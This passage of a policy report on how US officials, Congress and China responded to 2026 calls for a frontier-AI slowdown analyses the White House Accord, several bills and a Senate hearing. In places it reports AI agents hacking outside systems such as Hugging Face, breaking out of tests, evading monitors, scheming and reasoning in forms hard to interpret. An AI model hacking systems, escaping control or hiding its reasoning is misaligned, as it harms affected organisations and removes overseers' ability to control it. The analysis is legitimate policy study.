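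President Trump did talk about China. On Sunday 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next evening he wrote three posts on Truth Social, which Edelson (2026) quotes at length in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He described a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He told "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, and asked people not to kill the golden goose.

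One of these posts fits the backlash thesis badly. Trump wrote that his administration had stopped AI people "like Dario" from doing bad or potentially bad things and would continue to do so. He added that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies. He probably had in mind the June order that took Anthropic's models offline. He was taking credit for holding back an American AI company while rejecting calls to hold back the industry. Part of his complaint seems to be that executives were proposing the restraint instead of leaving the decision to him, so a developer that paused and let the White House announce it might meet less resistance than one that published an essay proposing a pause.

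Trump also wrote that America was leading China "by a lot". If so, a delay of a few months would do fairly little harm to that lead. The American experts' estimate that the lead is six months at most is a better argument against slowing down than Trump's.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepted more of the warning. He said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). On 17 September, the Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026) that the Pentagon would not slow its AI development, because adversaries would use the opportunity to gain ground. A week later, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong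 approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). With more than two million users on GenAI.mil, its own AI service, the Pentagon is speaking partly as a large customer.

"Unilateral" is an odd word for proposals that asked for international cooperation, but no agreement with China existed, and the legislation that Amodei later outlined would bind only American labs. To the Pentagon, a slowdown of the whole American industry looks much like one company pausing alone. A law covering every American developer would stop OpenAI from overtaking Anthropic during a pause, but it would not restrain Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

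Axios reported in December that David Sacks, still one of Trump's AI advisers, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leading companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, because a large developer can afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But an executive's warning can be true even if the executive profits from it, and the plan applies to frontier labs, which already spend billions. Anthropic would be among the first companies whose training the government could block.

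None of this reporting links a lost contract to the calls. By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, but it did so to carry out the supply-chain designation, which arose from a dispute over terms of use. Meanwhile, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the rest of the administration's quarrel with the company a "kerfuffle" that was over. The replies therefore support the backlash thesis on how officials would talk, but not yet its prediction that they would move business to a rival.

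### The White House Accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after his posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

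1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

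Under the first layer, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The accord, which the president signed, therefore covers the danger of models acting on their own. The newspaper account of August's briefings on the government's reviews had not mentioned that danger.

Trump's AI "constitution" creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

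Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will check against.

The accord largely concedes the danger, since asking boards of directors to watch for biological risks and runaway agents would make little sense if a conspiracy had invented them. The accord has no penalties and came five weeks before an election in which AI had become an issue, so a cynic would call it an easy way to calm voters. But its December deadlines fell after the election, which counts against that explanation.

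The accord does not endorse slowing development. Basu summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Mascellino's summary includes no capability level at which a company must stop.

It does leave room for a developer to stop on its own. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a model in training has learned to evade its monitors. The board committee, which is supposed to see that the company fixes the problem, could reasonably halt the training run until engineers understood the cause. The company could then tell the White House that it was keeping a promise to the president. Officials might still dislike the delay, but they would have a harder time calling it a conspiracy.

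The accord also gives officials a new reason to think a pause is unnecessary. In the second section's first example, a pause had a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6. An official who believes that audits halve the probability of harm, from 2% to 1%, will put the benefit at 5, which is less than the cost, and prefer to carry on.

Audits may not deserve that much trust. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer is an internal team that would give such warnings. The accord's outside auditors and board committee are more useful additions, provided they see the warnings and can act on them.

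The Pentagon had also distinguished between kinds of AI danger. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Michael called the weaponization of AI models concerning in June. In September he dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity. The two positions are compatible for someone who worries about people misusing AI but thinks machines beyond human control are fiction. A developer that paused because outsiders could turn its model into a weapon could quote Michael's June remarks, while the Pentagon would be more likely to dismiss a pause over loss of control.

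### Beijing's reply

The Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, said in an editorial on 13 September that Amodei's essay was "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". A Chinese-language commentary on the same theme, 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), appeared that day and blamed America's "tech right". China's government was milder in its reported replies and did not call the slowdown a Cold War tactic. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

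China's commerce ministry accused America of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry" in a separate dispute, some days before Amodei's essay appeared. The ministry was responding to the FBI, the NSA and CISA, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models.

The Global Times editorial accused Amodei of using safety as cover for containing China, and his own words made that accusation easy to support. The editorial did not deny that AI is dangerous, and said that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the paper that Amodei wanted China's help to slow AI down while trying to cut off its access to chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models.

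Chinese state media have their own reasons to say this, but analysts outside China see the same difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. ABC News quotes her as saying that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint.

Some Chinese engineers see the competition much as American ones do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that if he slacked off or delayed training, other companies would build the same models anyway. He felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

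More senior people differ in emphasis. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, called in a recent article for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the article may concern foreign spies as much as AI systems that don't follow instructions. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount", a position similar to Michael's on America. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

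### The Trump–Xi summit

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, between Trump's posts and the accord. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the next round of the dialogue will take place in November. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's account calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

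The channel was the more concrete result. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had worked on it in meetings with Chinese officials the previous weekend, and that some people compared it to the Cold War's red telephone. Nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

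Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing when AI agents escaped control, and this one might serve that purpose. It could also help with a pause. If an American lab stopped training after an alarming test, Washington could tell Beijing why before Chinese intelligence started guessing. But neither government's account of the summit mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

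Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work, a week after the summit. A government can agree to report accidents to a rival but refuse to help prevent them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit strategic weapons.

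### How a Chinese limit would change the American calculation

A Chinese promise to slow down would not change the danger, but it would change two other terms of the inequality: r, the share of the danger removed, and c, the loss from each month of slowdown. The earlier example had H at 1,000, q at 2% and a slowdown of three months. If all American labs slow down and China does not, suppose that r is 0.2 and c is 2. The benefit is 4 and the total loss is 6, so the country is worse off by 2. If China accepts the same limit and keeps to it, suppose that r rises to 0.5 and c falls to 0.5, because neither country gains much ground. The benefit is then 10 and the total loss 1.5, so the country is better off by 8.5.

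The limit has to be credible, because a secret violation would be worse for America than an open refusal. Suppose that China agrees but carries on in secret, and that America loses ground twice as fast because it does not know it should respond. The cost is then 12 against a benefit of 4, a loss of 8. If v is the probability that China keeps its word, the slowdown is worthwhile when

8.5 × v > 8 × (1 − v)

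which requires v to be just under one half. Few officials in Washington would put it that high. But if inspectors could expose cheating after one month, and America then went back to full speed, the loss would fall to about 2.7 and v would need to be only about one quarter. The figures are invented, but better inspection reduces how much Washington has to trust Beijing whatever the exact values are. The tools for pacing that the July letter asked for could matter more to a sceptical official than any assurance from Xi.

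Amodei's essay offers another way to limit what America gives up by slowing down. If chip controls and a crackdown on distillation hold China back, America can slow down without losing its lead, whether or not China agrees. That appeals to officials who would never rely on a Chinese promise. But this approach conflicts with seeking an agreement. The more America restricts China's computing power, the less reason China has to sign anything, and the more reason to suspect that an American safety finding is a pretext.

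China is behind, so an equal limit on both countries would keep it in second place, and a country that expects to catch up within months has a lot to lose from that. Beijing would probably want something in return for accepting, such as chips, and Washington would then be giving up part of the lead it was trying to protect. A limit at an absolute level of capability, such as the one OpenAI proposed, would be easier for China to accept, because it could keep catching up until it reached that level.

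### Danger, messenger and acting alone

American officials rejected the calls for different reasons, and a verified Chinese limit would answer only some of them.

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Main objection | Would a verified Chinese limit answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | 10 September | The danger is exaggerated | No |
| President Trump | 13–14 September | The danger is exaggerated, Amodei is insincere, and China would gain | Only the part about China |
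| Scott Bessent | mid-September | America must stay ahead | Mostly |
| The Pentagon's top AI officer | 24 September | America would disarm alone | Yes |
| David Sacks | after the November plan | The companies want rules that suit them | No |

The best evidence for an official who doubts the danger is a government test that repeats the developer's result. Michael's appeal to the free market would be hard to maintain if CAISI or the NSA had found the same thing. His successors may also change their minds after an incident worse than the one at Hugging Face.

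When officials distrust the people calling for a slowdown, the evidence needs to come from someone else. Trump attacked Amodei by name, although Altman and Musk had made the same call that weekend, and Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that suited it. The employees' letter is a little harder to dismiss in this way because its signatories worked for competing companies and took some risk by signing, though many AI employees own shares in their employers. A finding from a government laboratory, or from a rival with nothing to gain, would avoid most of this suspicion.

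Coordination would remove the objection to acting alone. Officials who sincerely hold that objection should want to find out whether China would accept a limit, and should fund research into how to verify one. By that standard, it does not look like Trump's main objection, because he refused to slow down alone and a few weeks later turned down calls to work on safety with China. Bessent, who spent a weekend arranging the incident channel, does somewhat better by the same standard.

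Even if neither country gained on the other, a joint slowdown would still postpone the benefits of AI to each country's own economy, which Trump's golden goose and Gao's "Development is paramount" both refer to. An official who expects AI to cure diseases or pay off the national debt will count every month of delay as a loss, whether or not China slows down too. The inequality can include this loss as a part of c that no treaty reduces.

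A developer considering a unilateral pause would face all of these objections, because an official who dislikes the pause can use whichever is most convenient. Its position would be stronger if it could present its finding with a government test and some sign that rivals had the same problem.

### What the agencies may think in private

The loudest replies came from the president, his advisers and the Pentagon's technology offices. They are political appointees or customers who want more AI. None of the replies in the table came from the NSA, CISA or CAISI, whose staff study the dangers of particular models. When the NSA and CISA spoke publicly that month, in their advisory with the FBI, it was about Chinese copying.

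Outsiders can infer very little from analysts' silence on the calls. Those who privately favoured a slowdown were unlikely to say so in the week when the president was warning traitors and leakers, and those who thought the idea foolish had no need to speak. The government and AI companies also hold discussions in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with the companies on secret safety measures. The public cannot tell whether any of these measures involve delaying a model.

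The administration's public statements have also been a poor guide to its actions. In late July Trump told reporters "I don't want to restrict", less than three weeks after his officials had finished approving OpenAI's customers one by one. His speeches would not have led anyone to expect those approvals or the June order against Anthropic.

Agencies take President Trump's posts as guidance, and he would find it embarrassing to praise a company for acting on warnings he has called a conspiracy. The September replies are therefore fairly good evidence of how officials would first respond in public if a developer paused. The standards due on 31 January will be better evidence of what the agencies are prepared to accept. If they require a company to halt training after certain findings, the government will have adopted in writing something that Trump dismissed in September.

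## What Congress has said and done about superintelligence

By December 2026, members of Congress had given many warnings about superintelligence and written several bills on it, but the main measure they had enacted was an order to the Pentagon to form a committee.

### The steering committee on AGI

The order is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defence policy, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the secretary of defense had until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Congress gave them six tasks:

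1. write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach AGI
2. forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
3. assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI
4. analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect future commanders
5. draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems, including ways for people to override them
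6. study how adversaries could use advanced AI against the United States, and how to defend against it.

The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and must publish the report's unclassified part. The White House accord's minimum standards are due on the same day. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

The law is evidence that Congress thinks AGI deserves senior military attention, but it is much less relevant to pauses. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the text does not define AGI. Of the six tasks, the fifth comes closest to loss of control, but none concerns what the Pentagon should do when a supplier stops work on a model for safety reasons. Emil Michael, who dismissed the "doom loop" of AI predictions in September, and the under secretary for intelligence, who oversees the NSA, both have seats because of their offices.

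The vote is also weak evidence of what individual members think. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that House and Senate negotiators put the provision, section 1535, into their compromise version of the defence bill. The bill covered a whole year of defence policy, and some members who voted for it may not have noticed the provision.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warn in *The NDAA* that the committee could become a formality. It has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. As of 30 June, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law does not require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee, and his letter suggested a focus on competition with China.

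The Pentagon's record on AI oversight gives more reason for doubt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had in effect chosen speed before the steering committee was due to exist, writing in a January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

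Two other parts of the same law would be more useful to a developer worried about theft. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI contractors and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks, roughly the same comparison as in the inequality. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. A company that paused training to repair its defences could say it was following a priority Congress had written into law, but the act would offer less support to one that paused because it could not control its model.

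### The bills

Five proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the government some power over frontier models.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Could it stop a model? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Only if the developer refuses to take part in testing | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
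| Senate safety draft | Sens. John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Yes, before release | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Yes, in an emergency | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | In an emergency | Introduced, with no majority behind it in September 2026 |
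| Superintelligence ban | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Yes, from development onwards | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |

#### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It would cover any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. The department would offer classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". These include loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary, and scheming, in which an AI system deceives the people who run it.

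A developer could not release a covered model without taking part, and would pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules. But the bill does not make release depend on the results, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model right after receiving an alarming report about it.

Under the bill, the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options, including nationalization, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Congress would have test results before deciding whether to stop anyone, which is sensible if there is enough time to wait for them.

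The bill defines loss of control so broadly that one part of the definition covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English when a user has asked for French. If government testers found "loss of control" in every model, the label would not help officials identify which developer's finding was serious.

The bill's text does not seem to have changed since 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in September 2026, citing the recent break-ins by AI agents (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By then the administration was doing some of this testing informally. Hawley said he was glad but wanted "a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The bill had gone to the Senate Commerce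 Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different bill.

#### The draft that would let the government block a release

Cruz negotiated with Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms that Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models, and they had not published a text.

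Two senior Republicans were discussing a power that the White House had left out of its June executive order. Like the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, the power would apply only to finished models, so developers could keep training regardless. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. That description omits loss of control, even though AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

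*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Six days later, the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

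#### A kill switch and a ban

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill days after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require a way to switch off the most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without the switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered. Moran said that AI should keep advancing, and he did not see the bill as slowing progress.

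Sanders and Casar would go much further and ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their proposal would pause development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

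The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Depending on the exact wording, this could cover existing models such as Mythos 5, given Anthropic's test results on biological weapons. A ban on models already on sale would have far more opponents than a ban on a future superintelligence.

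The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it, and the House was about to recess until after the election. Even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who campaigns for AI safety laws, wanted "a more measured approach".

#### Which agency would decide

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk. A draft released in June would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the bill has lost support among Democrats and safety groups because of this provision. Trahan said the bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public can see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

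As her remark suggests, four of the five proposals choose an agency other than the NSA, which has its own use for a model that hacks well. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, Trahan and Obernolte chose Commerce, and Sanders and Casar want a new department. If one of these bills passed, a developer could bring its finding to an agency with less reason than the NSA to want the model kept running. But Trahan objected to secrecy, so there is little basis for saying she designed her bill for this purpose.

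### The hearing on rogue AI

On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He invited Sam Altman, who declined.

Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued for stronger safeguards alongside continued development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", she said, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits.

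Neither Ernst nor Peters called the danger a hoax. Their objection depends on what China does, so it is closer to Treasury Secretary Bessent's than to the president's. A limit that inspectors could verify would address much of it. Both were also talking about the country as a whole (by "we," Ernst meant America), and the reports of the hearing do not record either of them saying how they would treat a single company that stopped.

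Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted the premise. He asked why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls closely. This is a good argument that Beijing would not tolerate loose agents, but a weaker one that it would limit what Chinese labs train, since a government can forbid rogue agents on its networks while urging its companies to build better models. Beijing might also misjudge whether it can control a system, as OpenAI did.

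If a developer pauses over loss of control, Gallego's point is another reason to think a Chinese rival would gain little by continuing with the same kind of system. The point does not apply to a pause over a biological or cyber finding, because a model can obey its operators perfectly while helping them attack someone else.

The witnesses gave senators reasons to worry that had little to do with China. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, called the recent incidents warning shots. When Gallego asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. He also thought labs could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, and he recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development.

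Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that ran the utility's equipment and tried thousands of passwords. It failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. An official who heard only his account would probably ask for money for utilities, rather than the inspection of a training run that Hobbhahn's remarks alone might prompt.

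Most of the other Republicans stayed close to the president's position, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Rick Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life. Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough.

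Members of Congress had linked the race with China to loss of control before any agent broke out of a test. In June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Mark Beall, who had helped write the Gladstone report, testified. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said nobody should release an AI system, whether American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Ro Khanna, who has since taken over Krishnamoorthi's role, responded to Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026 by calling for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

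### Leaders who resisted a vote

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, has given perhaps the most direct answer to the backlash thesis of any senior American politician. On 15 September 2026 he said that AI companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". He then ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying America would "lose our edge to China".

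Johnson was therefore willing to tolerate a unilateral pause, which officials would punish according to the backlash thesis, but not a halt for the whole industry. His position makes sense for someone who believes in free enterprise and thinks the danger is overstated. On this view, a company may do what it likes with its own product, and its American rivals will keep the country ahead. Tolerance is the lowest degree of welcome, and Johnson expressed it when no leading developer had stopped. He also controls no AI contracts. He might react differently if the leading company stopped.

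In the Senate, Thune kept working on the draft with Klobuchar but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution that was ready for a vote, and Cruz asked whether the parties could agree at all. On 29 September, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass another bill, his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Cruz blocked it, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

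Senator Mark Warner has argued that America can strengthen AI safety without losing to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). His view deserves some weight because he reads classified intelligence as part of his job, though colleagues with similar access disagree with him.

Members of both parties showed real interest, but some of it concerned other harms. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. At the September hearing Ashley Moody, a Republican, spoke about fraud and harm to children. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of an adverse incident includes damage to labour markets. Stopping training because a model evades monitoring does nothing to protect children from chatbots, and very little to protect workers from losing their jobs to models already on sale.

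The day before the hearing, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He also wants criminal penalties for hacking to apply to both. Politicians can agree more easily on blame for past damage than on limits on future models, because assigning blame requires no judgement about superintelligence.

### What the November elections changed

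Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups supporting AI safety did well and the industry's did poorly, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

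Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in early January will lapse, so Hawley and Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran, and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is next in line. On 7 October she published an AI safety framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). On the same day a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Lieu has privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

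Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. The easier route may be the defence authorization act, which produced section 1535. Congress passes one every year, and presidents are reluctant to veto it. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A clause like that can pass without anyone having to win a debate about superintelligence.

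### Whether any bill would protect a developer that pauses

Judging by their text or reported terms, none of the five proposals would reward a developer for pausing or protect its contracts during the pause. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing requirement would still apply to a company that had paused, because it covers anyone who has designed or begun to train a large enough model. The paused company would at least receive a formal government report on its system, which might confirm what the company had found.

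The liability proposals would give developers some indirect incentive to pause. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A developer that expected to pay for all of it would have an expected liability of $200 million, so a pause that halved the risk would be worth $100 million to the company. Under Hawley's recklessness standard, a company that stopped after a bad test would also have a better defense in court than one that carried on. But the test report could hurt the company's case if it resumed too soon, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

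Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the September hearing, recommended holding developers strictly liable, at least for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A developer would then owe just as much after an accident however careful it had been, but a pause might still prevent the accident.

Sanders and Casar's bill would keep a developer that paused from losing ground to American competitors, because they would have to stop too. It would also largely remove the antitrust risk. But Chinese developers could continue until diplomats reached an agreement, and Ernst and Peters were worried about losing ground to China.

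Congress could easily draft narrower protections. One would state that a documented safety pause does not count as acting against administration policy under the June memorandum, so officials could not cite the pause to end a contract. Another would exempt from antitrust law an agreement between developers to stop after a model fails a government test. A senator who agrees with Johnson that companies should slow down if they want to would have little reason to object to the first.

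### From Congress to the agencies

The congressional record shows which powers members are prepared to give an agency, but the agency may not want those powers or may decline to use them. Members also do not decide whether the NSA keeps using a model or the Pentagon renews a contract. All five witnesses at the 30 September hearing came from outside government, so it provided no information about how CAISI or CISA would judge a pause.

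Intelligence officials also brief some members in private. Warner's bill and Cruz's emphasis on biological and nuclear threats might reflect those briefings, but the public cannot tell whether they do or are just the senators' own opinions. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders arranged a separate private briefing for 16 September with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. None of the three spoke for an agency.

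A survey published in September polled people closer to those who would handle a developer's finding. Dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI, and nearly half of the respondents had worked or were working in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). That 10% should not replace the 2% in the inequality's first example, because the chance that people eventually lose control of AI is much larger than the chance that one developer's next model causes it. The substitution would raise the benefit of a pause from 10 to 50, against a cost of 6. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey. Still, these officials would be unlikely to dismiss a loss-of-control finding as science fiction.

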